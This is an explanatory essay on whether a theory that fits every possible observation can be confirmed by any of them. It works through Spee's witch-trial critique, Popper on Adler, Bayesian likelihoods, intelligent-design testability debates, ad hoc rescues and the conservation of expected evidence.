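# Does a Theory That Fits Every Possible Observation Gain Support from Any of Them?

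## A theory that explains whatever happens

Some theories can account for any possible observation in their field. Philosophers of science have long asked whether the observations such a theory fits are evidence for it, and probability theory makes the question fairly exact. People who hold such a theory tend to think the observations obviously support it because it has never failed to fit them, while critics find that same record suspicious.

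An early example comes from the German witch trials. In 1631 a printer at Rinteln published *Cautio Criminalis*, an attack on the trials by the Jesuit priest Friedrich Spee, without Spee's name and, according to the encyclopedia article at New Advent, without his permission. Spee wrote from his own experience, probably mostly in Westphalia.

In *A Skeptic Looks at Witch Hunting* (an English extract from his book), Spee follows an imaginary defendant called Gaia through a witch trial. The judges treat an immoral life as strong evidence against her, because one evil leads easily to another, and a good life as equally strong evidence, because witches try to look virtuous. When guards take her to prison, the judges see fear as a sign of a guilty conscience and calm as typical of witches. If she answers the charges one by one, they count her eloquence as new evidence. If she confesses under torture,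 they consider her guilt proven, and if she keeps silent, they conclude that she is using sorcery to do so. If a neighbour hears that someone has denounced her and runs, they take it as a sign of a guilty conscience, and if she stays, they say the devil is holding her there. Spee asks "how she can ever escape, no matter how innocent she may be".

Taken singly, some of these steps are not mad. A guilty prisoner might well be frightened, and a guilty prisoner might well put on a brave face. The fault only appears when someone sets the two side by side, and in any one trial, as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, points out, the court hears just one of them. (Yudkowsky also gives the theorem that rules the judges' reasoning out: no hypothesis can gain from every possible outcome of the same observation.)

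### The man who drowns a child and the man who saves one

The best-known modern complaint of this kind is about psychology. In *Science*, a lecture on what separates science from pseudo-science, Karl Popper (1957) recalled that his friends in Vienna in 1919 were excited by Marx, by Freud, and by Alfred Adler, who traced human behaviour to feelings of inferiority. They admired these theories most for how much they could explain. Once converted, they saw confirming instances everywhere.

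Popper, who had worked with Adler in clinics for working-class children, once described to him a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler analysed it without difficulty, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that with this new case, he supposed, the experience had become thousand-and-one-fold.

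Popper's joke made the serious point that Adler had interpreted each case in the light of earlier ones and then counted it as further confirmation. If the earlier interpretations were no sounder than the new one, a thousand of them provide very little support. Popper thought each case showed only that it *could* be interpreted in the light of the theory.

Popper imagines two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. On Freud's theory, the murderer suffers from repression (of some part of his Oedipus complex, say), while the rescuer has achieved sublimation, the redirection of a drive towards something admirable. On Adler's theory, both men suffer from feelings of inferiority. The murderer needs to prove to himself that he dares to commit a crime, and the rescuer that he dares to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no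 human behaviour that either theory would fail to explain. Admirers took this as the strongest argument for the theories, but Popper came to think it was their weakness.

Popper thought much of what Freud and Adler said was important. He did not conclude that they were wrong, and he allowed that a pseudo-scientific theory may happen to be true. He objected to analysts' belief that their clinical observations confirmed the theory. He held that these observations could no more confirm it than the confirmations astrologers find every day could confirm astrology.

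### What exactly the question is

An explanation is a claim about how an observation and a theory are connected, and is not itself evidence. When an analyst explains the rescue by sublimation, the evidence, if there is any, is the rescue. We can then ask whether the rescue is evidence for the theory, and also whether the general claim that the theory explains everything we have seen is a reason to believe it.

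Newton's theory of gravitation explained both the tides and the elliptical orbits of the planets, and an early admirer could have praised it in much the same words that Adler's admirers used in 1919. The praise alone therefore doesn't distinguish the two theories. They differ in how they would have fared if the observations had been different. *Bayesian view of scientific virtues*, from the mathematical explanation website Arbital, notes that anyone could derive the same predictions from Newton's laws. Square orbits would have contradicted those predictions, whereas it is hard to see what the child could have done that would have contradicted Adler's theory.

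### Priors, likelihoods and odds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* starts from the idea that beliefs come in degrees, which can be written as numbers between 0 and 1 that obey the laws of probability. Let H be a hypothesis and E an observation. The *prior*, P(H), is the probability of H before taking E into account. The *posterior*, P(H|E), is its probability afterwards (the bar means "given"). The *likelihood*, P(E|H), is the probability of E if H is true.

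The likelihood, P(E|H), is easy to confuse with the posterior, P(H|E), and the two can be very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) uses the example of a random American alive at the start of 2000. About 57% of those who died that year were 75 or older, but only about 8% of those 75 or older died. It is therefore tolerable to infer that someone who died was probably old, but terrible to infer that someone old probably died. How well a theory accounts for an observation is at best a matter of P(E|H), but people want to know P(H|E).

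Bayes' theorem connects the two. By definition P(H|E) is P(H and E) divided by P(E), and P(H and E) equals P(H) × P(E|H). Hence:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

Write the same line for not-H, divide the first line by it, and P(E) cancels. What remains is the theorem in its odds form:

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)]

The odds on H after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by how many times more likely the observation is if H is true than if H is false.

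Spee tells a joke about a missing goat that a coven had supposedly eaten at a witches' sabbath, but that a soldier had actually stolen. Suppose a court suspects a woman of stealing such a goat and puts the probability of her guilt at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. (All the numbers here are invented.) She confesses under torture. Guilt explains the confession very well, since a guilty woman would confess under this torture 95% of the time, but an innocent woman would confess just as often. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 4.

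Suppose instead that she tells the court where the goat's hide is buried, and searchers find it there. If a guilty woman would do this 60% of the time and an innocent one 2% of the time, the ratio is 0.60/0.02 = 30, the odds become 30 to 4, and the probability of guilt rises from 20% to about 88%. A guilty woman was more likely to confess (95%) than to reveal where the hide was (60%), yet the confession was worthless as evidence and the hide was strong evidence. Spee made the same point without the arithmetic, citing the Caroline Code, the criminal law of the Holy Roman Empire, as his authority that a court should believe a confession under torture only if it contains things that no innocent person could know or say.

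E *confirms* H when P(H|E) is greater than P(H), even slightly, so confirmation need not be proof. If the prior P(H) is neither 0 nor 1, E confirms H exactly when E is more likely if H is true than if H is false. If innocent women held out slightly more often, and confessed 90% of the time, the confession would confirm the woman's guilt by raising its probability from 20% to about 21%.

The *Bayes factor* is the likelihood of the data under one hypothesis divided by the likelihood under another. In the case of the hide, the Bayes factor for guilt against innocence is 30. People with quite different priors can often agree on a Bayes factor, so it is useful here for separating what the observation contributes from what each person already believed.

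Likelihoods are harder to compare for theories like Adler's, for two reasons. First, "Adler's theory is false" covers every other account of human behaviour, each with its own likelihoods, so the same observation can favour Adler's theory over one rival and count against it relative to another. Second, nobody has worked out what the likelihoods are. Interpreting a murder after the fact is different from having given it a high probability beforehand. The same man cannot both drown the child and die saving it, so even if a theory's adherents can explain either outcome, the theory cannot give each a probability of 95%.

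### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that when people use a measure as a target, it tends to stop measuring what they chose it for. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes Goodhart's original 1975 wording, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control.

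The law applies to theories because people treat the number of observations a theory explains as a sign that it is true. This is reasonable, because true theories tend to explain a lot. But a theory can also score well by being flexible enough to fit any observation, so people who choose theories by this score will choose flexible ones along with true ones. By Adler's own count, his theory had a thousand successes and no failures.

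### Three answers

Popper held that observations do not support a theory that would have fitted any of them. In his view, confirmations should count only if they result from risky predictions, ones that could have refuted the theory. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains, he also thought that evidence never makes *any* theory more probable, so in the Bayesian sense Einstein's theory got no confirmation either. Philosophers who do believe in confirmation have defended a similar requirement. Ronald Giere argued that the facts a scientist uses to construct a model provide no evidence for it, because they had no chance of refuting it.

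On a milder view, the theory gets some support, but less than a bolder rival gets from the same success. Arbital's article imagines two early students of gravity, Thag and Grek. Thag's theory is that rocks do what they want, which explains equally well why a rock goes up, goes down or does something else, so it can fairly be read as giving each outcome a probability of one third. Grek puts 95% on "down". When the rock falls, the Bayes factor is 0.95 to 0.33, or about 3 to 1 in Grek's favour, but Thag's theory still gains support relative to any theory that predicted the rock would fly upwards. If the rock had flown upwards, Thag would have come out ahead of Grek by about 13 to 1. On this view, "no support" is too harsh. Vagueness protects a theory from a large loss of support, but the theory loses some ground each time a bolder rival turns out to be right.

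Others hold that the answer depends on how the theory fits everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example Colin Howson gave in reply to Giere. An urn holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a large number of tickets, putting each one back, finds that 30% are black, and concludes that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. If 70% of the draws had been black, they would have concluded 70%. The procedure produces a hypothesis that fits whatever is drawn, and by ordinary statistical standards the draws support that hypothesis very well.

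Adler, too, always reached a diagnosis that fitted. If the draws from the urn are evidence and his clinical cases are not, the objection to Adler must involve more than the fact that his theory would have fitted anyway. The difference presumably has something to do with the model being fitted. The urn model is a well-understood description of random draws with one unknown number, and there are good reasons, independent of the result, to think that it applies.

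## Four ways a theory can be compatible with every outcome

The word "unfalsifiable" lumps together cases as different as Howson's urn and Adler's clinic. At least four quite different things can make a theory compatible with every outcome:

1. The theory is probabilistic. It makes some outcomes likelier than others but excludes none, so no finite run of data contradicts it. "This coin is fair" is the standard example.
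2. The theory is vague: it gives definite probabilities but spreads them over many outcomes. Suppose someone thinks that a coin comes from a factory whose coins have every possible bias, from always tails to always heads, in equal numbers.
3. The theory gives no probabilities until someone adds auxiliary assumptions (further claims that connect it to observations), and nobody has independent grounds for any. "An intelligent designer made the vertebrate eye" may be a theory like this.
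4. The theory is adjustable. Its supporters fill in the details once they know the outcome, as a few eighteenth-century chemists did when they gave phlogiston, the substance they thought escaped from burning things, a negative weight.

A real theory can be compatible with every outcome in more than one of these ways. Adler's theory implied nothing about how a particular child would behave until someone added assumptions about that child's feelings, and Adler added those after he heard about the case.

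### A fair coin

Popper called a theory falsifiable when it is logically inconsistent with at least one possible observation. The hypothesis that a coin is fair, with a 50% chance of heads on each toss, is consistent with every finite sequence of heads and tails. Even a hundred heads in a row would be astonishing but would not contradict it. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2007) points out in *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?* that the hypothesis is therefore unfalsifiable.

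The fair-coin hypothesis is also very easy to test. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that the coin lands heads 80% of the time. If 100 tosses give 52 heads, the Bayes factor is about 300 million to 1 in favour of the fair coin. If they give 80 heads, it is about 235 million to 1 against. Ten minutes of tossing can give very strong evidence either way, so it would be strange to class this hypothesis with astrology.

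Popper's criterion also has the odd result that some design hypotheses count as falsifiable. Sober invents a hypothesis called purple-ID, according to which an omnipotent being wanted, above all else, for everything to be purple. This is falsifiable because we see things that aren't purple. The bare statement that a designer made the vertebrate eye is falsifiable too, because it entails that vertebrates have eyes.

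Popper knew that probability statements were a problem, so he proposed that scientists treat a hypothesis as false when something happens that the hypothesis makes very improbable. He thought only convention could settle how improbable it had to be. The statistician Ronald Fisher reasoned similarly about significance tests. He argued that if we observe something that a hypothesis makes very improbable, then either the hypothesis is false or something very improbable has occurred. This is true, but it doesn't tell us which of the two is the case.

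Very improbable things happen all the time. If a coin is fair, any particular sequence of 100 tosses has a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, so a scientist who applied almost any probability cut-off to the exact sequence would reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair, whatever the sequence was. Sober notes that a hypothesis can make each observation in a large data set very probable but the whole set very improbable. If it gives each of 1,000 independent observations a probability of 99%, the probability that all of them occur is about 0.00004.

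One could apply the cut-off to the number of heads instead, which is roughly what statisticians do. A fair coin gives between 40 and 60 heads in 100 tosses about 96% of the time, so 90 heads would count strongly against the coin being fair. But the result depends heavily on what we choose to count, and a cut-off for one hypothesis alone doesn't take its rivals into account. If the tosses alternated between heads and tails throughout, the total would be exactly 50 heads, the most probable number for a fair coin, yet we would still suspect a trick, because we can think of another hypothesis (someone rigged the tosses to alternate) that makes this sequence enormously more probable.

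A better criterion than falsifiability therefore has to account for probabilities. In *Intelligent Design, Testability, and Heuristics*, Sebastian Lutz (2025) proposes that a theory is testable, relative to some auxiliary assumptions, if it entails an observation that the auxiliaries alone do not entail, or makes some observation more probable than they do. The hypothesis that a coin is fair meets this definition. An observation confirms a theory only if the theory makes it more probable, so a theory that changes no probabilities can neither gain nor lose support from any observation.

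The fair-coin hypothesis is compatible with every observation statement, yet it asserts a good deal. This also corrects the old complaint that theism asserts nothing because it is compatible with every observation statement. Lutz (2011), in *Empiricism and Intelligent Design I*, recommends that critics drop the claim about compatibility and argue directly that theism asserts nothing observable. Popper's question about what would falsify a theory is still useful because, as Lutz remarks, people are too generous when they list what follows from a theory and much more restrained when they list what would falsify it.

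### A coin of unknown bias

The factory hypothesis is also compatible with every sequence, and like the fair-coin hypothesis, it gives heads a probability of one half on the first toss. Their predictions differ over a long run. In 10,000 tosses, the fair-coin hypothesis gives a probability of about 96% to a proportion of heads between 49% and 51%. The factory hypothesis gives that range about 2%, the same as any other range of that width.

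Vagueness is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on the question. The fair-coin hypothesis is extremely vague about the next toss but precise about the long-run proportion of heads. In both cases, the hypotheses assign probabilities to the possible results, so anyone can calculate how much a given result supports or counts against each hypothesis.

### The designer of the eye

Of the theories that seem to give no numbers at all, intelligent design is the one philosophers have debated most closely. Young Earth creationists hold that God designed living things, that humans share no ancestors with other species, and that life is at most 10,000 years old. Scientists have strong evidence against the last two claims. Supporters of intelligent design often defend something much more modest. The minimal version, which Sober calls mini-ID, is only the claim that an intelligent designer made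 the complex adaptations of organisms, such as the vertebrate eye.

Since Darwin, biologists have argued against intelligent design by pointing out that many adaptations are imperfect. Stephen Jay Gould's example was the panda's "thumb", a crude spur of bone that the animal uses to laboriously strip bamboo. Gould argued that an intelligent designer would have given it something better. Creationists reply by asking how Gould knows what the designer wanted. Sober thinks this is a good reply, but that it exposes intelligent design to a different and equally serious criticism.

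That criticism rests on the premise that testing is comparative. To test mini-ID, we need an observable prediction that conflicts with a rival, such as evolutionary theory or (before 1859) the looser idea that chance produced the adaptations. The fact that vertebrates have eyes can't test mini-ID, because the claim that chance produced their eyes also entails that they have them.

To get more predictions out of mini-ID, we have to add auxiliary assumptions. The same is true of physical theories, which, as the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem emphasised, make no testable predictions on their own. To predict the next eclipse, for example, we need the positions of the earth, moon and sun as well as the laws of optics. Similarly, if we assume that a designer of the eye would have wanted it to have certain features, then mini-ID predicts those features.

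But we can't just invent the auxiliaries, since we could then make any theory fit the data or conflict with them. Sober therefore requires independent reasons for accepting the auxiliaries, meaning reasons that don't assume the theory under test is true and don't rely on the data we are using to test it. Astronomers meet both conditions because they have evidence about the positions of the earth, moon and sun that doesn't come from the eclipses in question.

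It is obvious why a test should not assume the theory. Sober gives a logical argument for why the data should not justify the auxiliary assumptions either. Let N be any theory and O any observation, however irrelevant to N. For example, N could be Adler's theory and O the fact that there was a solar eclipse on 29 May 1919. Since O is true, "not-N or O" is also true, because an "or" statement needs only one true half. Anyone who accepts N must reject "not-N", which leaves O. So Adler's theory, with "not-N or O" as an auxiliary assumption, entails that the eclipse happened. The same argument works for any theory and any observation, so if the data could justify the auxiliaries, every theory would "predict" everything that has ever happened.

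The last premise is that nobody has independent evidence about the designer's goals and abilities. Several supporters of intelligent design concede this. The textbook *Of Pandas and People* left the question of what kind of designer it was to religion and philosophy, and Phillip Johnson, in *Darwin on Trial*, called the designer's motives "mysterious" and "inscrutable". Sober concludes that without such evidence, mini-ID makes no predictions that differ from those of its rivals, so we cannot test it against them. Neither the panda's thumb nor the excellence of the eye is therefore evidence for or against it.

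The biochemist Michael Behe argues that evolution cannot produce "irreducibly complex" systems, which stop working if they lose any one of their parts. Sober replies that even if Behe were right, he would only have shown something about what evolutionary theory predicts, and design would still make no predictions of its own. Behe could show at most that evolutionary theory makes such systems improbable, and rejecting it for that reason would repeat the mistake of rejecting a theory because it gives an observation a probability below some cut-off.

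Another loophole lets any theory appear to make a successful prediction. For any theory, the statement "If the theory is true, the earth is not a cube" is well confirmed, since we know that the earth is not a cube. Together with the theory, this statement implies that the earth is not a cube, which looks like a successful prediction. Lutz closes the loophole by requiring the auxiliaries to form an "honest set", in which every statement has good support and which includes everything that this support depends on. An honest set that contains the conditional statement must also contain the fact that the earth is not a cube, so the theory adds nothing to the deduction.

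### Is Sober too strict?

Maarten Boudry and Bert Leuridan argue in *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2011) that Sober's restriction on auxiliaries would force him to reject kinds of everyday reasoning that are clearly valid. For example, a family might come home to a broken window, find that only a violin is missing, and conclude that a burglar broke in and wanted the violin. Their only evidence about what the burglar wanted is the missing violin, which is also what they are trying to explain, yet their reasoning seems sound.

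Sober could answer that the family already knows a lot about burglars, who generally take things they can use or sell, and that nobody knows anything comparable about makers of eyes. That seems right, but general knowledge about burglars doesn't single out violins, so the rule against using the data probably needs some loosening.

Boudry and Leuridan agree that the design argument fails, but they think it fails because it clashes with the evidence and does not unify what we know as a good theory should. They also reject Sober's criticism of arguments from imperfection like Gould's. Part of this dispute may be about which design hypothesis is being tested. The panda's thumb is a problem for the hypothesis that the designer was highly competent and cared about pandas, but it is hard to see how it could clash with the hypothesis that there was a designer of some sort.

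Another reply is that we already know many intelligent agents and can use their behavior to estimate what a designer would do. Lutz discusses attempts to do this by the philosopher Lydia McGrew and by Casey Luskin, and objects that they assume a designer who makes decisions much as humans do. The design hypothesis doesn't include that assumption. For any designer who would probably want an eye with certain features, we can consistently describe another who probably wouldn't. McGrew's approach could supply likelihoods for the narrower hypothesis that the designer resembles a human engineer, but anyone who adopts that hypothesis has to accept the evidence against it as well as the evidence for it, and the panda's thumb is presumably evidence against it.

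To turn mini-ID into an ordinary vague theory by averaging over all the possible designers, we would first have to decide how probable each designer is. Those probabilities are auxiliary assumptions too, and nobody has independent grounds for them either.

A more technical objection concerns the comparative standard itself. Lutz (2011) argues in *On Likelihoodism and Intelligent Design* that Sober's argument relies on a contentious hidden premise, and that given one very weak further assumption, design *is* testable against evolutionary theory by Sober's own standard. A companion paper, *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability II* (Lutz 2011), shows how a theory that predicts nothing can pass such a test, using an example that Sober credits to Greg Mougin. One hypothesis is that God created the eye, and the other is that Jones used birth control. We know that Jones is sexually active, and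 we then learn that Jones is pregnant. Birth control would have made the pregnancy less likely, while God's creating the eye does not change its probability. The likelihoods differ, so the pregnancy favours the hypothesis that God created the eye over the birth control hypothesis.

We clearly learn nothing about God or eyes from this. Lutz concludes that we should ask instead whether adding a theory to our background knowledge changes the probability of any observation. By that standard, the claim about the eye has no bearing on Jones, and intelligent design in general is still untestable. The objection therefore weakens Sober's definition of testability more than his conclusion.

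Lutz allows that an untestable claim may still be useful as a framework for developing a testable theory. Adding a testable statement to the claim isn't enough. "There is a designer, and cats have holes in their fur where their eyes are" makes a true prediction, but that prediction doesn't depend on the designer. Supporters of intelligent design would have to specify what the designer intends and then look for signs of it, such as honest answers to questions, or the granting of people's wishes for potatoes but not for exploding kittens. No uncontroversial messages from a designer have been found so far. In the meantime, the claim might give somebody a reason to look for evidence, even though no evidence would yet support it.

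### Rescues after the fact

Some supporters of intelligent design insist that it is falsifiable. They claim that a scientist could refute it just by showing that purely physical or chemical causes can produce complex information like that in a genome. Sober is not convinced, because a mindless cause can have an intelligent cause behind it. A printing press produces a newspaper, for example, but a person set the type. Sober therefore thinks supporters "always have a way out". If biologists found mindless causes for the information in a genome, supporters could place the designer one step earlier, then another step earlier, and finally outside space and time.

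Young Earth creationists have defended their theory in a similar way against the evidence of starlight. If the universe is only a few thousand years old, we should not be able to see stars whose light takes longer than that to reach us, but we do. Some creationists answer that God created the light already on its way to us. Lutz explains that their theory is falsifiable, and false, if we keep standard physics as an auxiliary assumption, but untestable if we give up standard physics.

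Philosophers call rescues like these *ad hoc*. The phrase ordinarily means only "for a specific purpose", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it is unclear why that should be suspicious. Astronomers proposed an unseen planet specifically to explain the irregular orbit of Uranus, and they found Neptune, though the same move failed for Mercury. Popper therefore called a conjecture ad hoc if scientists introduce it to explain a particular difficulty and also cannot test it independently.

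Phlogiston with negative weight is the textbook case. If burning things give off phlogiston, it makes sense that a log leaves only a little light ash. But metals get heavier when they burn, which is hard to explain if they are losing something. If phlogiston has negative weight, a metal that loses some will gain weight. If this assumption implies nothing else, it is ad hoc in Popper's sense. If defenders apply it to everything that burns, it has more consequences, but one of them is that the log should get heavier too. To explain the ash, they need another assumption, that wood also loses ordinary matter.

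The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three senses of "ad hoc" distinguished by the philosopher Elie Zahar. A hypothesis is ad hoc<sub>1</sub> if it has no new consequences compared with its predecessor. It is ad hoc<sub>2</sub> if nobody has verified any of its new predictions, either because they failed or because no one has tested them. It is ad hoc<sub>3</sub> if it changes the auxiliary assumptions in a way that conflicts with the guiding ideas of the research programme. Giving phlogiston a negative weight for metals alone would be ad hoc<sub>1</sub>. A general version would be ad hoc<sub>2</sub> until one of its new predictions was verified. Since phlogiston was originally conceived as one material ingredient of bodies among others, a negative weight was arguably also ad hoc<sub>3</sub>.

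It is less clear why any of this should count against a hypothesis. Popper thought it circular to explain a fact with a theory and then cite that fact as the only reason to believe the theory. This seems mistaken, because the theory is used only to explain the fact, not as evidence for it. Popper also objected that an ad hoc change does not make a theory more testable. This objection is more persuasive, though philosophers have disputed it too.

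Jarrett Leplin thought that calling a hypothesis ad hoc is a criticism of the theory it is meant to rescue. On his account, a hypothesis is ad hoc if it has little support and merely hides deep problems in a theory that needs to be replaced or revised. This fits Einstein's complaint about the contraction hypothesis, which held that objects moving through the aether (the medium that was supposed to carry light) shrink along their direction of motion. It also fits the neutrino, a then-undetected particle that Wolfgang Pauli proposed to save the existing physics, but physicists later detected it. Scientists change their minds about which hypotheses are ad hoc, and partly for this reason some philosophers doubt that a general theory of what makes a hypothesis ad hoc is worth having.

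Imre Lakatos preferred to judge a whole series of repairs to a theory. In his account, scientists in a research programme keep a "hard core" of claims and adjust a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses around it whenever observations conflict with their predictions. He accepted this practice but required each new version to predict some new and unexpected fact. At least some of those predictions also had to succeed for the programme to make empirical progress.

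### Which theories have a likelihood

To use Bayes' theorem, we need the likelihood, P(E|H). Probabilistic and vague theories both give one for every possible result, so their compatibility with every result doesn't stop us from working out how much support they get.

A theory without supported auxiliary assumptions doesn't give a likelihood, the probability of an observation if the theory is true. Sober would leave the likelihood undefined. Lutz finds it more plausible that a theory which predicts nothing leaves every observation with the probability our background knowledge already gave it. The choice makes no practical difference here, because we can't calculate a posterior without a likelihood, and if we use the background probability, the posterior equals the prior.

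Adjustable theories are harder to assess. The finished version often has a likelihood close to 1, because its supporters built it to fit. The theory as it stood before the result has no likelihood unless someone can say how probable each of its possible versions was. Suppose there were 20 versions, all equally probable given the core idea, and each guaranteed a different result. Whichever result occurs, one version fits it perfectly, but that version had only a twentieth of the core idea's prior probability. The core idea's likelihood is 1/20, the same as if its supporters had assigned equal probability to the 20 results in advance.

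## Why no theory can be confirmed by every possible outcome

Spee's judges took both fear and calm as signs of witchcraft. No consistent set of probabilities allows this for any hypothesis, and the proof uses little more than the definition of conditional probability.

### The prior is an average

Suppose an observation must have exactly one of the outcomes E<sub>1</sub>, E<sub>2</sub>, …, E<sub>n</sub>. If H is true, it is true along with exactly one of these outcomes, so we can split its probability into parts:

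P(H) = P(H and E<sub>1</sub>) + P(H and E<sub>2</sub>) + … + P(H and E<sub>n</sub>)

By the definition of conditional probability, each part P(H and E<sub>i</sub>) equals P(H|E<sub>i</sub>) × P(E<sub>i</sub>). Writing Σ for the sum over all the outcomes, we get:

P(H) = Σ P(H|E<sub>i</sub>) × P(E<sub>i</sub>)

The probabilities of the outcomes add up to 1, so the right-hand side is a weighted average. The prior is the average of all the posteriors we might end up with, each weighted by how likely we are to end up with it. Subtracting P(H) from both sides gives:

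0 = Σ [P(H|E<sub>i</sub>) − P(H)] × P(E<sub>i</sub>)

Each bracket is the amount by which one outcome would change the probability of H, and the weighted changes add up to zero. A possible outcome can therefore raise the probability of H only if another possible outcome would lower it.

Yudkowsky called this *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. According to LessWrong, a discussion website, it also goes by the name "law of total expectation".

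With only two outcomes, E and not-E, the equation becomes:

[P(H|E) − P(H)] × P(E) = [P(H) − P(H|not-E)] × P(not-E)

The left side is positive exactly when the right side is, so E confirms H only if not-E would disconfirm it. Yudkowsky applies this to the argument that the absence of sabotage was evidence of a Japanese-American "fifth column", a hidden group of enemy agents. Anyone who accepts that argument must also accept that sabotage would have been evidence against such a group.

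Finding a piece of evidence and failing to find it can change a hypothesis's probability by very different amounts. An essay on the website Read the Sequences points out that a missing observation is very weak evidence against a hypothesis if the observation was unlikely anyway, citing gaps in the fossil record. Suppose a biologist thinks there is a 50% chance that some intermediate species existed and, if it did, only a 1% chance that anyone would have found a fossil of it by now. A fossil would show that the species existed, while the lack of one lowers the probability from 50% to about 49.7%.

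### Fear and calm in prison

Suppose a judge puts the probability that a prisoner is a witch at 0.2. He expects a witch to be frightened with probability 0.8 and an innocent woman with probability 0.6, since prison frightens innocent people too. The probability that he will see fear is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.64. If he does, the probability that she is a witch rises to 0.16/0.64 = 0.25. If he sees calm, which has a probability of 0.36, it falls to 0.04/0.36, or about 0.11. The average of these two results, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.64 × 0.25 + 0.36 × (0.04/0.36) = 0.2, the probability he started with.

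Suppose he would raise his probability that she is a witch to 0.4 whether she were frightened or calm. The average of his possible posteriors would then be 0.4, but it should equal his prior of 0.2, so he has made a mistake. He can't fix it by choosing different likelihoods, because the probabilities of being frightened and being calm must add up to 1 for witches and also for innocent women. If witches are frightened more often than innocent women are, they must be calm less often.

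A bookmaker could make money from this judge. In the morning, the judge thinks 20 thalers is a fair price for a ticket that pays 100 thalers if the woman is a witch, so he is willing to sell the bookmaker one for 20. By evening, whatever he saw in her cell, he thinks the fair price is 40, so he buys the ticket back at that price. He was bound to lose 20 thalers whether or not she was a witch.

The mistake is much worse for the prisoner because it compounds. Raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies the odds by 8/3. If the judge starts at 0.2 and multiplies the odds by that much for each of her past life, her manner in prison, her reply to the charges and her conduct under torture, he ends up about 93% sure that she is a witch, and he would be equally sure about every woman he tried.

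### Two theories about a die

This theorem allows a theory compatible with every outcome to gain support from some of them.

Suppose there are only two candidate theories about a die, each with a prior probability of 0.5. Theory V, the vague one, gives each face a probability of 1/6. Theory S, the specific one, gives a six a probability of 0.9 and each other face 0.02. If the die shows a six, the probability of V falls to (1/6)/(1/6 + 0.9), or about 0.16. If it shows a three, the probability of V rises to (1/6)/(1/6 + 0.02), or about 0.89. V is compatible with every roll, and five of the six faces would confirm it because S gives them a much lower probability than V does. The overall probability of a six is 0.533, so the expected probability of V after the roll is 0.533 × 0.156 + 0.467 × 0.893 = 0.5, which must equal its prior.

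Whether a roll confirms V depends on V's rivals. Suppose we add a third theory, which assigns probability 0.9 to a three and 0.02 to each other face, and start all three theories at probability 1/3. A three now lowers V's probability to about 0.15, although V assigns that roll the same probability as before.

Popper's complaint about Adler therefore needs qualifying. If some rival theory made the rescue of the child less likely, a follower of Adler may be entitled to say that the rescue confirms Adler's theory, but not that the drowning and everything else the man might have done would have confirmed it too.

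The gains and losses also balance only for someone who holds the prior being updated. Someone who knew that V was true would expect a roll of the die to raise an undecided onlooker's confidence in V from 0.5 to 0.77 on average, and someone who knew that S was true would expect it to fall to 0.23. The onlooker considers the two theories equally likely, so the onlooker expects an average of 0.5. Evidence still tends to move people towards the truth, but they can't tell in advance which direction that is.

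### Changes of mind that we can see coming

The theorem is compatible with our often being able to predict which way our confidence will move. Suppose a botanist is 95% confident that all the foxgloves on an island are purple, and thinks that if she is wrong, half of them are white. The probability that a plant picked at random is purple is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975, so she can be almost sure that looking at one will raise her confidence. But a purple plant would raise it only from 95% to about 97.4%, while a white one would reduce it to zero. The 97.5% chance of gaining about 2.4 points exactly balances the 2.5% chance of losing 95.

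Yudkowsky has described learning about a subject, changing an opinion, and then realising that almost any specific fact would have pushed the opinion the same way. The post *Understanding Eliezer’s “Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction”* shows that the theorem covers this case. If almost everything we might learn would raise our probability for H, and not even a rare result would lower it much, then the average of our possible posteriors is higher than our stated prior. That prior is too low, and we should raise it before we learn anything.

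One reader of the post offers the planning fallacy as an everyday example. People estimate how long a project will take as if it will go smoothly, though if asked, they would say that something will probably go wrong. Learning of any setback would make them expect a later finish, so they can move the date now without knowing what the setback will be.

### Investigations with nothing to lose

A related rule applies to justification, even if we don't measure it with probabilities. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, defines a "no-lose investigation". Someone knows that she will investigate a claim p between now and a particular later time, and three conditions hold:

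1. She has no justification for believing p now.
2. She knows now that at the later time she will have no justification for believing not-p.
3. She knows now that if p is true, she will have justification for believing p at the later time.

Titelbaum argues that, apart from a few exceptions, a correct theory of justification will not allow anyone to be in this position.

The target is reliabilism, which in its simplest form holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Jonathan Vogel had raised a problem for this view with the story of a driver called Roxanne. Her fuel gauge works, but she has never checked it and has no reason to think either that it works or that it doesn't. She looks at it, sees "F", and concludes that the tank is full. From the reading and the full tank, she deduces that the gauge was right this time. She does this every day, with different readings,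 and eventually concludes that the gauge is reliable because it has been right every time.

Roxanne's reasoning has clearly gone wrong, since she never checked the tank with a dipstick. But the gauge is reliable, so according to simple reliabilism she has justification for each belief about the fuel and for whatever she deduces from those beliefs. If the gauge had been broken, she would have reasoned in exactly the same way and found nothing that counted against it. If she understands all this beforehand, she has a no-lose investigation, because she knows it can't count against the gauge.

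Titelbaum's other story is about a king who has heard from an unreliable source that the jester Giacomo is a ladies' man. To settle the matter, the king orders Giacomo, on pain of death, to spend the evening describing his conquests. He must tell true stories if he is a ladies' man and invent convincing ones if he isn't. Giacomo tells story after story, all of which happen to be true. It would be absurd if the king now had justification for believing the rumour, because he would have got it simply by ordering favourable evidence.

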